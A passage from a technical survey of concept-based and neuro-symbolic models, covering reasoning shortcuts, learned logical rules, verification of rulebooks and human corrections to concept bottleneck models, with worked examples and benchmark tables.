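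On tasks of moderate size, the search is fast despite the worst case. Takemura and colleagues ran it on eight tasks from rsbench, a collection of benchmarks for reasoning shortcuts, and stopped after finding 10,000 solutions. No search took longer than about half a second. The table gives five of the tasks. Kandinsky uses images of coloured geometric shapes, and BDD-OIA uses real dashcam images. The last column counts only shortcuts that use each concept exactly once.

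| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two binary digits differ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of some digits from 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums of digits from 0 to 9) | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Kandinsky, simplified | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

For the last two tasks, they applied the rules to only two to eight invented examples, so the full training data may allow fewer shortcuts than these examples do.

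They also tried to repair each task by fixing the meaning of one output at a time until no shortcut remained. One fixed output was enough for the digits from 0 to 4, and two were enough for MNIST-EvenOdd. Kandinsky needed all eight of its outputs fixed, and BDD-OIA needed all 21. With so few examples, the rules in those two tasks did almost nothing to ground the concepts.

### Shortcuts in trained models

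When a task has many shortcuts, a model can still learn the intended concepts, but in benchmark tests it usually doesn't. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained three standard systems (DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks) on MNIST-EvenOdd, where each training example is a pair of handwritten digits with their sum. All three had concept F1 scores of only 4% or 5%. On Kand-Logic, a version of the task with coloured shapes, they scored 20% to 25%. On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog scored 8%.

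Galván-López and colleagues compared the accuracy of answers and concepts on 4-by-4 Sudokus made of handwritten digits. An earlier method, which searches for digit assignments compatible with the label, correctly judged 76% of the boards as valid or invalid but read only 32% of the digits correctly. This can easily happen in Sudoku because consistently renaming all the digits on a valid board produces another valid board.

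Such concepts can fail on new data. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the training pairs contain two even or two odd digits, and the test pairs contain one of each. The same method identified 27% of the test digits correctly and got 5% of the sums right.

Apart from the Sudokus, these tasks come from rsbench, whose designers chose tasks that shortcuts affect. The results are therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to gauge how often it occurs in real applications.

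With a test set of labelled concepts, it is simple to detect a shortcut in a trained model. One common measure, concept collapse, is the share of possible concept combinations that the model never predicts. It detects a model that classifies both 2 and 5 as "4", but it is zero for a model that only swaps pedestrians and red lights.

Without concept labels, one can still look for shortcuts by training several models and comparing their concepts. If the models all predict the task labels well but disagree about the concepts, at least some of them have taken a shortcut. Agreement doesn't rule out shortcuts, because all the models may have taken the same one.

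If a model has only swapped the names of concepts, a person can swap them back after looking at a few examples. Renaming cannot help when the model has merged two concepts, because one value represents both.

### Removing alternatives

The formula for the number of shortcuts has four ingredients that a designer can change: the rule, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the set of mappings that the network can learn. The digit example shows how much some of these changes achieve. Here is how many of the 60 assignments survive each addition:

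| Added to the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | Assignments left |
|---|---|
| Different digits must get different values | 36 |
| A label for whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| A label for the product of the digits | 4 |
| Labels for both the product and the larger digit | 1 |
| The sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |
| Concept labels for one digit in each sum | 1 |

**More tasks.** The second, third and fourth rows show multi-task learning, in which one set of concepts has to satisfy several rules. Addition and multiplication both ignore the order of the digits, so 4 and 5 can still be swapped, as can 3 and 2. Marconato and colleagues write that sums and products together leave only the intended assignment, which is therefore wrong for their own example. Adding a task that compares the digits removes this ambiguity. Each extra task needs its own labels, and how to find tasks that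 complement each other this well is an open problem.

A designer could prevent some of these errors by adding a rule, such as that a red light and a green light never appear together. A model that recognises green lights can then no longer report a pedestrian in front of a green light as a red light. This works only if the training data contains such scenes and the added rule is true. The rule may be false at a large junction with several sets of lights. This remedy isn't available for digit sums, because changing the rule would mean changing addition.

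**Reconstruction.** The first row shows the best result a reconstruction penalty can achieve. A second network redraws the input from the concepts, which fails if two different digits share a value. But 36 of the 60 assignments give each digit a different value, and redrawing works equally well for all of them. Redrawing a street scene is also far harder than redrawing a digit. Contrastive learning has a similar effect without a second network, by training the model to assign the same concepts to slightly altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images.

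**Processing each part of the input separately** rules out some wrong mappings. The digit example assumed that the program reads each image separately. A network that processed both images together could also confuse the left digit with the right one. In the traffic example, only one of the 27 mappings would remain if the "pedestrian" value could depend only on pedestrians and the "red light" value only on lights. But someone would first have to isolate the relevant parts of every image, and automatic object detectors make mistakes.

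The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves. In the worst case, this requires labelled examples of every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. A network that reads each object separately needs fewer labels, because a label for one 4 then applies to every 4.

Several simple remedies do little on their own but can work well together. Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested three on MNIST-EvenOdd: reconstruction, a penalty that pushes the model to use all concept values about equally often, and labels for every 4 and every 9. With DeepProbLog, no single remedy raised the concept F1 score above 7%, but the penalty and labels together raised it to 96%. Logic Tensor Networks reached 98% with the same pair. The semantic loss reached only 31% with this pair and 35% with all three remedies, so the right combination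 evidently depends on the system.

### One labelled example per concept

Prototypes make better use of a few labels. The network turns each image x into a vector z(x), and the prototype m_c of a concept c is the average vector of its labelled examples. The probability of a concept depends on how close the image lies to each prototype:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖z(x) − m_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖z(x) − m_c′‖²)

The sum covers all mutually exclusive concepts, such as the ten digits. Training on the rule pulls the vector of an image without a concept label towards prototypes that would fit its task label, and more strongly towards those already close. An image that looks like the labelled 4 is therefore more likely to end up as a 4 than as another digit that would also fit that label.

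Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave each system one labelled image per concept. As a control, they pretrained an ordinary extractor on the same labelled images and more than 150 altered copies of them. The table gives DeepProbLog's concept F1 scores. BDD-OIA needed more labels, so they labelled 21 concepts in each of 126 images and made no altered copies.

| Task | No concept labels | Pretraining on the labels | Prototypes |
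|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 4% | 55% | 96% |
| Kand-Logic | 25% | 91% | 94% |
| BDD-OIA | 8% | 5% | 16% |

The digit result is strong evidence for the method, since the same labels achieved much less without prototypes. On Kand-Logic, nearly all of the improvement came from the labels. On the driving images, a score of 16% means the concepts were still mostly wrong, and scores varied so much between runs that the difference from 8% may be due to chance. Prototypes made the model use a wider range of concepts there, reducing collapse from 82% to 35%.

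Every concept should have an example. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave no example for one concept in Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94% to 65%, and when two concepts had no example, it fell to 42%. They also prove that one example of a concept can remove as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence of it, assuming that images of the same concept form a separate cluster around one prototype. This assumption is plausible for handwritten digits but much less so for "pedestrian" in a street scene.

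The results can also vary between training runs. Galván-López and colleagues reran the prototype method with the semantic loss on MNIST-EvenOdd, using ten random starting points. It read 85% of the digits correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points, because some runs still learned shortcuts. The original paper had reported 98%, with a standard deviation of one point. Given the same labels, Galván-López and colleagues' own method, Soft-PNet, reached 96%, with a standard deviation of six points. They have not yet tried it on driving data.

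No remedy is known to remove all the shortcuts on BDD-OIA. Of the ten remedies that Marconato and colleagues review, four failed to do so, including concept labels and prototypes, and nobody had evaluated the other six on that dataset.

### Making the ambiguity visible

When shortcuts remain, a model could at least assign low confidence to the concepts they affect. For an image labelled "stop", it might give equal probability to "pedestrian only" and "red light only" while remaining certain about a green light. A user would then know which part of an explanation to distrust. Standard models instead tend to be very confident about wrong concepts.

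One reason is the independence assumption. Most concept extractors predict a separate probability for each concept and multiply them, which keeps the reasoning fast. Such an extractor can represent uncertainty about which of the two concepts is present only by giving each a probability of 0.5. Multiplying then gives "neither" a probability of 0.25, so the probability of stopping drops to 0.75. Training penalises this because the label is "stop". To bring the probability of stopping to 1, the extractor has to assign a probability of 1 to at least one of the concepts, even though nothing in the data indicates which.

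An extractor without the independence assumption can assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the two combinations and 0 to "neither". The car then stops with certainty, and the probabilities still show doubt about the reason. Marconato and colleagues report a proof by van Krieken and colleagues (2025) that, for most inference layers, the assumption prevents a model from representing its shortcuts in this way.

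A method called bears gets around the assumption by training an ensemble of extractors. Each extractor still treats the concepts as independent, but the method rewards them for fitting the labels in different ways. One may report pedestrians as red lights and another may do the opposite. Averaging their predictions gives high uncertainty for these two concepts and low uncertainty for green lights, on which all the extractors agree. Five to ten extractors were enough in practice, but each one adds to the compute needed for training.

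NeSyDM needs only one extractor, a diffusion model. It starts with every concept hidden and reveals them step by step, taking into account what it has already revealed. In the traffic example, it might first decide at random whether there is a red light. If it decides there is, it can leave out the pedestrian; otherwise, it must include one. It can treat concepts revealed in the same step as independent, so existing fast reasoning methods still work. According to Marconato and colleagues, NeSyDM equals or outperforms bears in how well its confidence matches its accuracy and in recognising concepts in new kinds of data.

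Both methods can indicate where a human label would help most, but neither corrects any concept. Asking people to label the concepts the ensemble was least certain about reduced shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by a single ordinary model's confidence, which was often uninformative.

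## Learning the rules from data

A person can write down the traffic rule, but few people could write rules that separate 200 bird species, and nobody knows an exact rule for which patients will survive intensive care. In such cases a model has to learn its rules from examples. Most methods for doing this start with labelled concepts, as a concept bottleneck model does, and make the output stage produce explicit rules. In some methods the model predicts by applying the rules, while in others the rules only describe its predictions.

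### Reading a rule off a network

*Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) described an early family of such models. A Logic Explained Network takes concept values as input and predicts the output like any other network, but training pushes it to rely on few concepts. A program then turns its behaviour into a formula.

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, built a version that measures the importance of each concept. For concept j, γ_j is the sum of the absolute weights leading out of it, and its share of the total importance is

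α_j = exp(γ_j/τ) / Σ_l exp(γ_l/τ)

where τ controls how sharply the shares differ. Training minimises the output error plus λ times the entropy of these shares. The entropy is lowest when a single concept has all the importance.

Suppose a car's network ends up with shares of 0.48 for "pedestrian", 0.48 for "red light" and 0.04 for "wet road". The program drops every concept whose share is less than half the largest, which removes "wet road". For each example, it rounds the values of the other two concepts to true or false and records what the network does. The network stops the car for a pedestrian alone, for a red light alone and for both together. Joining these three cases with "or" and simplifying gives "pedestrian or red light". On real data, the program adds the most common cases first and stops when the formula's accuracy on validation data no longer improves.

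The table gives the results as percentages. The last two columns show how often the formulas agreed with the network's predictions, and how similar the concepts in the formulas were when Barbiero and colleagues retrained the network on different parts of the data.

| Task | Entropy-based network | Ordinary network | Decision tree | Agreement | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after intensive care | 79.1 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 79.1 | 28.8 |
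| Whether a country is an electoral democracy | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.6 | 90.9 | 46.3 |
| Even or odd digit | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Bird species | 93.0 | 93.1 | 81.6 | 99.9 | 35.5 |

The network loses almost no accuracy by producing formulas to explain its output, but it does not use the formulas to make the predictions. It receives 0.55 and 0.95 as different numbers, while the formula treats both as "true". The formula's answer differed from the network's for about one in five intensive-care patients.

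Making the network simpler does not necessarily make its formulas match its predictions better. Ciravegna and colleagues tested a strict design in which each neuron has only a few inputs, so that every neuron has its own formula. On the intensive-care data, the formulas from this design matched 52% of its predictions, compared with 88% for a looser design that removes only unneeded input concepts.

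### A new rule for each input

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, made the rule produce the prediction. Their Deep Concept Reasoner has a truth value and a vector for each concept, as a concept embedding model does. Neural networks use the vectors to write a rule, and the model evaluates that rule on the truth values. For the class "banana" and the concepts yellow, round and soft, it works like this:

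1. One network decides which concepts matter for this input. It picks yellow and round and ignores soft.
2. Another network decides whether each concept must be true or false. Yellow must be true and round must be false.
3. Together these choices form the rule "banana if yellow and not round".
4. The model evaluates the rule, taking the minimum for "and". If yellow is 0.9 and round is 0.1, "not round" is 0.9, and the result is min(0.9, 0.9) = 0.9.

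A lemon with 0.9 for yellow and 0.8 for round would get min(0.9, 0.2) = 0.2.

The two networks can also give intermediate answers. Let r_i be the relevance of concept i, s_i its role (1 for "must be true", 0 for "must be false") and c_i its truth value. Then

ℓ_i = min(max(1 − s_i, c_i), max(1 − c_i, s_i))

y = min over all i of max(1 − r_i, ℓ_i)

A concept with relevance 0 contributes a 1, so it cannot lower the minimum. The network sets each concept's relevance by comparing its score with the average, so a higher score for one concept lowers the relevance of the others. A user can adjust this comparison to get shorter or longer rules.

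The model in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* learned to add two handwritten digits with 97.4% accuracy without being given concept labels or the rule of addition. DeepProbLog, which was given the rule, reached 97.2%, and Logic Tensor Networks reached 98.0%. The learned rules were also correct, for example that the sum is 17 if the digits are 9 and 8 or 8 and 9. On another task, a rule contradicted an example's label, and the label turned out to be wrong.

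Across six datasets, the model improved on decision trees and logistic regression by up to about 25% in AUC. The gain was largest where the concept vectors held information that the truth values lacked. Using this extra information weakens the explanation, because the reader sees the rule and the truth values but not why the networks produced that rule. For example, the networks could reject a yellow object by producing the rule "banana if not yellow", which evaluates to 0.1 under the formula above. Information can therefore leak into the choice of rule even if none leaks into the truth values.

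The model also creates its rules only after it receives an input. Barbiero and colleagues can join all the rules it creates for the training data with "or" to get an overview, but they acknowledge that this summary may not match the model's exact reasoning.

### A stored set of rules

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, introduced, learns a fixed rulebook during training. Each rule marks every concept as required, forbidden or irrelevant. For each input, a neural network called the selector assigns a probability to every rule in the book. The prediction is

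p(y | x) = Σ_s p(s | x) · (truth of rule s on the concept values)

where the truth of a rule is the product of its conditions. Suppose the book for "banana" has two rules, "yellow and not round" and "green and not round". The concept values are 0.9 for yellow, 0.1 for round and 0.2 for green, so the rules have truth values of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the selector gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.684.

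In their experiments, Debot and colleagues rounded the concept values to true or false to prevent leakage through those values. After rounding, the first rule in this example is true and the second is false, so the prediction is 0.8, the probability of selecting the first rule.

The table compares the model with four others: a bottleneck whose output stage is a small neural network, a concept embedding model, the Deep Concept Reasoner, and a network without concepts. The figures are accuracies in percent, except for the birds, where they are AUC scores for ten species. Guessing would give an AUC of 50.

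| Task | Bottleneck | Concept embeddings | Deep Concept Reasoner | Memory Reasoner | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 97.4 | 92.4 | 90.7 | 97.3 | 83.3 |
| Same, no concepts for 0 and 1 | 72.5 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 94.7 | 83.3 |
| Celebrity photographs | 50.3 | 65.4 | 35.7 | 63.2 | 65.3 |
| Restaurant reviews | 83.7 | 83.3 | 67.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| Birds | 55.8 | 57.0 | 50.0 | 60.1 | 64.1 |

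The Memory Reasoner came within about four points of the network without concepts on every task. It beat that network on the digits, though the network's results there varied a lot between runs. The Deep Concept Reasoner did much worse here than in its original tests and was no better than guessing on the birds.

People can add rules to the book while training continues. In one test, Debot and colleagues made the book too small for digit addition, so the model learned a loose rule for the sum 3 that covered both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0. After they added the rule for 1 + 2, the learned rule narrowed to 3 + 0.

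### Checking the rulebook before use

Because the book is complete before the model sees its first real input, a program can check properties that must hold for every input. It doesn't need to know how the selector works. It only assumes that the selector picks one rule, and tries every choice:

(exactly one of s₁ and s₂) and (banana ⇔ (s₁ and yellow and not round) or (s₂ and green and not round))

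With three concepts and two rules, there are 8 × 2 = 16 cases. The property "never call a round object a banana" holds in all of them because both rules forbid "round", but "every banana is yellow" fails because of the second rule. For larger rulebooks, standard verification tools can replace checking every case. Debot and colleagues confirmed in this way that their celebrity model never predicts wavy hair for someone it classifies as bald.

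This kind of check is better suited to prohibitions than to obligations. Suppose a car's book for "stop" contains the rules "pedestrian" and "red light". If there is a pedestrian but no red light, the selector might choose the red-light rule, and the car would drive on because that rule is false. An engineer who needs a guarantee should instead have the model learn rules for "go" and check that every rule requires "pedestrian" to be false. The car will then never go when its extractor detects a pedestrian, whichever rule the selector picks.

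### What the selector hides

The selector is an ordinary neural network that usually reads the input itself, not just the concepts. Debot and colleagues prove that three rules are enough for it to produce any answer, whatever the concepts are. One rule is always true, one requires every concept to be present, and one requires every concept to be absent. The selector picks the first rule to answer "yes" and whichever of the others is false to answer "no". The concepts then contribute nothing to the answer, y, and the selector becomes, in their words, "a proxy for y".

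To discourage this, training rewards rules that resemble the examples they apply to. When the answer is "yes", the selected rule should match the example's concepts and mark a concept as irrelevant if the examples that share the rule differ on it.

The learned rulebooks show that this works only in part. With stubble as its only concept, the celebrity model learned three rules for black hair: "always", "if stubble" and "if no stubble". Its accuracy stayed high, so the selector must have detected the hair colour itself. Debot and colleagues agree that these rules are not meaningful. With twelve concepts, the rulebook still contained rules that required someone to be both bald and blond, which the selector can choose in order to produce the answer "no".

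The restaurant rulebook has an always-true rule for positive reviews and another for negative ones. Always-true rules undermine verification, because no check can establish that the model never calls a review with bad food positive. Some of the other rules overlap. A review with bad food, service that isn't good, ambience that isn't bad and no mention of noise satisfies one of these rules for "negative" and another for "positive". Because the concepts fit both answers, the selector determines which one the model gives.

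In the digit task without concepts for 0 and 1, the Memory Reasoner cannot express "1 and 3", so it learned the rule that the sum is 4 if one of the digits is a 3. That rule gives the right answer only if the selector has detected that the other digit is a 1. The model's 22-point accuracy lead over the bottleneck thus depends on information that the explanation leaves out.

When the concept list is complete, the selector can be given only the predicted concepts, not the images, so that it cannot use anything the concepts leave out. Debot and colleagues did this in the full digit task, and accuracy was still 97.3%. However, the selector is still a neural network, and its choices need a separate explanation.

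Later designs change the form of the rules. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning*, also learn rules that predict some concepts from others, such as "danger ahead" from "pedestrian". A neural network still predicts the first concepts in such a chain directly, and a neural selector still picks the rules. They accept that a stored rule may not hold in general when the concept list is too short, because only the selected rule has to give the right answer. In *LogicCBMs* (2025), small logic units learn how to combine pairs of concepts, for example with "and" or "or", and a linear layer adds up their weighted results. This allows more kinds of logic, but the prediction comes from a weighted vote among many small rules instead of from a single rule.

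### Rules that accompany a text classifier

*CLMN* (Yang, 2025) applied the Deep Concept Reasoner's idea to restaurant reviews. People had labelled some reviews for food, ambience, service and noise. ChatGPT suggested more concepts, such as cleanliness, and labelled further reviews. The system processes each review with a language model such as BERT and computes a vector for each concept.

The system then makes two predictions. A direct classifier combines the text features with the concept vectors and gives the final answer. Separately, two networks estimate each concept's direction and relevance and form a rule that makes the other prediction. With BERT, the direct classifier was 69.3% accurate and the rule 65.4%, compared with 69.5% for BERT alone. With an older type of language network, the direct classifier was 47.2% accurate and the rule 38.1%.

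The rules therefore accompany the prediction but do not produce it. Yang takes the gap between the two routes as a sign that the concepts cannot fully explain some labels.

Another problem is that the rule's formula, unlike the Deep Concept Reasoner's, has no term for whether a concept is true. If p_i is the direction of concept i and r_i its relevance, the rule's value is the minimum over all concepts of max(1 − p_i, r_i). An irrelevant concept can therefore decide the result, because a concept with direction 1 and relevance 0 makes the whole rule false. This means a reader cannot interpret such a rule as "positive because the food was good" in the ordinary sense.

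One of Yang's control experiments supports this doubt. When he trained the system without concept labels, the accuracy of its concepts fell from 86% to 26%, but the accuracy of its rules rose slightly, from 65.4% to 67.3%.

### When both the concepts and the rules are wrong

A model that learns its concepts and its rules together can get both wrong and still predict every training label. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls this a joint reasoning shortcut. In its example, a model sees two handwritten digits and has to say whether their sum is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. The model can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which is correct for all the training pairs. For an even digit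 followed by an odd one, it gives −1 instead of 1.

Bortolotti and colleagues count a solution as a shortcut only if renaming the concepts cannot repair it. A model that uses "no red light" in place of "red light" is harmless if its rule compensates for the change. For the traffic example, with all four combinations of pedestrian and red light in the training data, their formula gives 216 pairs of concept mapping and rule that fit the labels. Eight are the intended solution under different names, so the other 208 are shortcuts. With the rule fixed in advance, there were 26.

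In their experiments, remedies that work when the rule is given often failed when the model had to learn it. Concept labels are therefore even more important when the model learns the rules than when people write them by hand. All tests of the Memory Reasoner used these labels. The Deep Concept Reasoner found the right rules for addition without them, but the 19 possible sums constrain the digits far more than a yes-or-no label does.

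### Rules drafted by language models

A language model can draft rules from general knowledge instead of data, as in GAVEL's automatic rule writing. For example, it might use a given list of concepts to define a banana as "yellow and not round". These rules tend to be short and plausible, but nothing ensures that they fit the data or the network they are meant to describe.

A program can check that the draft rule uses only concepts the model has, and a logic solver can find contradictions with other rules and test required properties, as with a learned rulebook. Running the rule on labelled examples shows how many bananas it misses and how many other things it wrongly accepts. Including green bananas would reveal the gap in this draft. If the language model repeatedly revises the rule using the same examples, the final version needs testing on new ones, because it may fit the old ones only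 by chance. A person still has to judge whether the rule expresses what they want, because the examples may not cover every case.

A rule drafted by a language model could be added to a Memory Reasoner's rulebook in the same way as one written by a person. But the reasoner's accuracy may not show whether the drafted rules are good. When Debot and colleagues gave a Memory Reasoner rules from a decision tree, it did better on restaurant reviews than the tree did, even when it could not learn any rules of its own. The selector had compensated for mistakes in the tree's rules, and it could do the same for a language model's.

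### Whether a learned rule is an explanation

Many learned rules are too long to read. Based on research on human memory, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) estimate that a layperson can handle at most about nine terms. Rules from the looser design in *Logic Explained Networks* averaged about 16 terms on the intensive-care data, and those from decision trees averaged 67. A method that mines rules directly from data needed 1,352 terms to tell even digits from odd ones. The Memory Reasoner's rule for the sooty albatross requires 19 features to be present and the other 93 to be absent, so it is more like a full description of one typical bird than a reason for the classification.

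Rules can also change when the underlying facts do not. Retraining on a different part of the same intensive-care records produced formulas whose concepts were only 29% similar, although the network's accuracy barely changed. One formula from Ciravegna and colleagues' looser design predicts death if a patient has had a stroke, is old and does not have atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). The same design, trained to imitate another network's predictions for these patients, produced a formula that predicts death if a patient has had a stroke, has atrial fibrillation, is not of normal weight and did not have a high first severity score. Sicker patients get higher scores, so a doctor would have good reason to doubt that formula. Many combinations of the 90 patient features predict death about equally well, and which of them a network uses can depend on chance.

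Such a rule is poor evidence about medicine, but it could still be a good explanation of the network. Ciravegna and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose formula for "wolf" is "snow and trees". This is an absurd definition of a wolf, but an engineer can learn from it that the training photographs were biased and what to change. This works only if the network really relies on snow and trees. If the formula was extracted from the network after training, the engineer has to test that separately, for example by showing the network a wolf on sand.

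## Correcting a model by changing its concepts

An intervention, such as setting the car's "red light" value to 0 at a red shop sign, corrects one decision but does not change the model. The extractor will make the same mistake the next time the car passes the sign.

Two other corrections can affect more than one image. If the extractor keeps confusing shop signs with red lights, an engineer can retrain it on images with corrected concept labels. Retraining changes the extractor's weights, so it can change its predictions for any image, including those it used to get right. If the car stops for someone walking along the pavement, the "pedestrian" value is correct but the rule is wrong. Setting that value to 0 would get the car moving but make the explanation false. The engineer should instead edit the rule, for example to "pedestrian on the road or red light", which changes the car's behaviour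 in every later scene of this kind.

The concept values help to tell these cases apart. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer et al., 2023) points out that when correct concepts lead to a wrong output, either the concept list is too short for the task or the output stage relies on a misleading pattern. Correcting concept values cannot fix either fault.

### What an intervention does

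In a concept bottleneck model, an intervention has four steps:

1. The extractor predicts all the concept values for an input.
2. A person compares some of them with the input and finds a wrong one.
3. The person replaces it and leaves the others alone.
4. The output stage computes a new prediction from the edited list.

The replacement value depends on the model. If the output stage takes probabilities, the new value is 0 or 1. In some of Koh and colleagues' bird models, the output stage takes unbounded scores, so no score means "certainly true". They used the 95th percentile of the concept's scores in training for "true" and the 5th percentile for "false". In a concept embedding model, the person sets the probability p to 1 or 0, and the output stage then receives only the "present" vector or only the "absent" vector.

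Correcting a concept's value can help even if the concept doesn't cause the outcome. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong value for swelling can still improve the predicted grade.

On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues looked up the true values in the dataset instead of asking a radiologist, and most later experiments simulate a flawless expert in the same way.

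Independently trained models, whose output stage learns from true concept labels, gave the best results once all ten concept values were correct, but they were slightly less accurate than the other models without corrections. Replacing the small network in the output stage with a single linear layer made corrections less effective, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

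An expert's time is expensive, and few people would check 112 attributes of a bird. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways of ranking the concepts so that the most useful question comes first. The simplest is to ask about the concept the extractor is least sure of, which gives concept i the score

s_i = 1 / |ĉ_i − 0.5|

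Another is to ask about the concept whose true value would change the output most, on average:

s_i = (1 − ĉ_i) · D(ŷ if c_i = 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i · D(ŷ if c_i = 1 ‖ ŷ)

Here ŷ is the current prediction, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The two methods can select different concepts for the expert to check. Suppose a car's model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, which makes its probability of stopping 0.92. The first method scores the red light at 2.5 and the pedestrian at 3.3, so it selects the pedestrian. But ruling out a pedestrian lowers the probability of stopping only to 0.9, while ruling out a red light lowers it to 0.2. The second method therefore scores the red light at 0.23 and the pedestrian at 0.02, and selects the red light. It has to run the output stage 2k + 2 times for k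 concepts, which is usually a small burden compared with the expert's time.

On the bird photographs, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 when the least certain concepts were corrected first. On SkinCon, a collection of photographs of skin diseases, the second method did best, though its advantage over random order was smaller. Shin and colleagues also tried correcting the most inaccurate value first, which worked very well on every dataset. Nobody can do this in practice, because it requires knowing the true values, but its success suggests that the practical methods miss many of the extractor's confident mistakes.

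One question can also settle several concepts. For example, "What colour is the wing?" covers every wing-colour attribute. With the birds' attributes in 28 such groups, asking about the least certain groups first halved the error after seven questions, compared with 11 in random order. With a fixed number of questions to share among many images, asking more about the difficult images worked better than asking equally often about each.

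Correcting every concept reduced the error on the bird dataset to zero, but this result makes the method look better than it is. The dataset's concept labels describe the species, so each correction gives the model a typical feature of the right answer. On the skin photographs, about 29% of the answers were still wrong after every concept was set to its true value.

### Corrections that make the output worse

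Replacing a model's predicted concept values with the true ones can lower its accuracy. Koh and colleagues trained one knee model jointly, with so little weight on the concepts that its concept values matched their names poorly, and putting in the true values slightly increased its error. On the skin photographs, Shin and colleagues found that corrections raised the average error under every training method except independent training, whichever concepts they chose to correct. They suspect that the concept list was too short and that the output stage depended on information leaked through the predicted concept values, which corrections remove.

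A reasoning shortcut can make a truthful correction dangerous. Suppose the car has swapped its two concepts and a pedestrian is crossing at a green light. The car assigns 0.9 to "red light" and 0.05 to "pedestrian", and it stops because the two errors cancel out. If a passenger correctly sets "red light" to 0, the probability of stopping falls to 0.05. The passenger would also have to set "pedestrian" to 1 to make the car stop again.

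People who prepare the data can also cause harm through the common practice of entering 0 when a feature is not visible. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs for which the model already had every concept right. The corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern still has black wings when they are out of view, and entering 0 for that feature steers the model toward another species.

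Majority voting, which gives all birds of a species the same labels, has a different drawback. Most black terns in the photographs have black underparts, but some have white ones. If the model learned only from the majority label, correcting the underparts of one of these exceptions to "white" can make it predict the wrong species, whereas the false value "black" leads it to the right one. Shin and colleagues warn that the same could happen to people. If most physicians in the training data are white and race is one of the concepts, a model might recognise an Asian physician as a physician only after misclassifying his race.

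### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that correcting the concepts of many of the more accurate concept models helps least when conditions differ from training. This is when a person's help should be most valuable, since a radiologist, for example, can still read a noisy X-ray. The researchers added noise that turns scattered pixels black or white, then corrected the concepts one after another. Even with every concept correct, concept embedding models remained much less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones, while an ordinary bottleneck reached the same accuracy on both.

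The difference comes from how much information about the noisy image remains after a correction. In an ordinary bottleneck, a correction replaces a concept's predicted value with a constant, so correcting every concept removes all information from the image. In a concept embedding model, setting p to 1 selects the "present" vector, but the network has computed that vector from the noisy image. The vector therefore still carries extra information about the image, in a form that was absent from the output stage's training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

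Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept's vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

c_i = c̄_i + (1 − H(p_i)) · r_i(x)

Each concept has one such vector for "present" and one for "absent". The part c̄_i is the same for every image, and r_i(x) carries the extra information. H, the entropy of the predicted probability p_i, is 0 when the extractor is certain and 1 when p_i is 0.5. At p_i = 0.9, the method keeps about 53% of the extra part, and at 0.5 it keeps none. The method relies on extractors being less certain about unfamiliar images, as they were about the noisy birds. If an extractor were confidently wrong, the method would still keep most of the extra part.

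After corrections on noisy images, MixCEM was more accurate than the other models that let extra information through. The largest gap was about 48%, over concept embeddings on animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts. MixCEM's predictions were still unreliable without corrections. On bird images with a quarter of the concepts, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced its accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7%, while the accuracy of concept embeddings fell from 74.4% to 24.1%. MixCEM also does not solve the problem of noise that hides a concept from the expert, who then cannot correct it.

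### Remembering a correction

Steinmann and colleagues added a memory so that a person doesn't have to correct the same mistake repeatedly. For each corrected image, the memory stores the correction and the extractor's activations just before the concept values. For each new image, the system finds the stored mistake with the most similar activations. If the distance between the activations is below a threshold, the system applies the same correction, and otherwise it leaves the prediction unchanged.

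The car could learn to ignore the shop sign after one correction. But if the threshold is too large, the car might also apply "no red light" to a similar scene with a real red light. Steinmann and colleagues therefore look for the largest threshold at which the stored corrections do not reduce accuracy on known examples.

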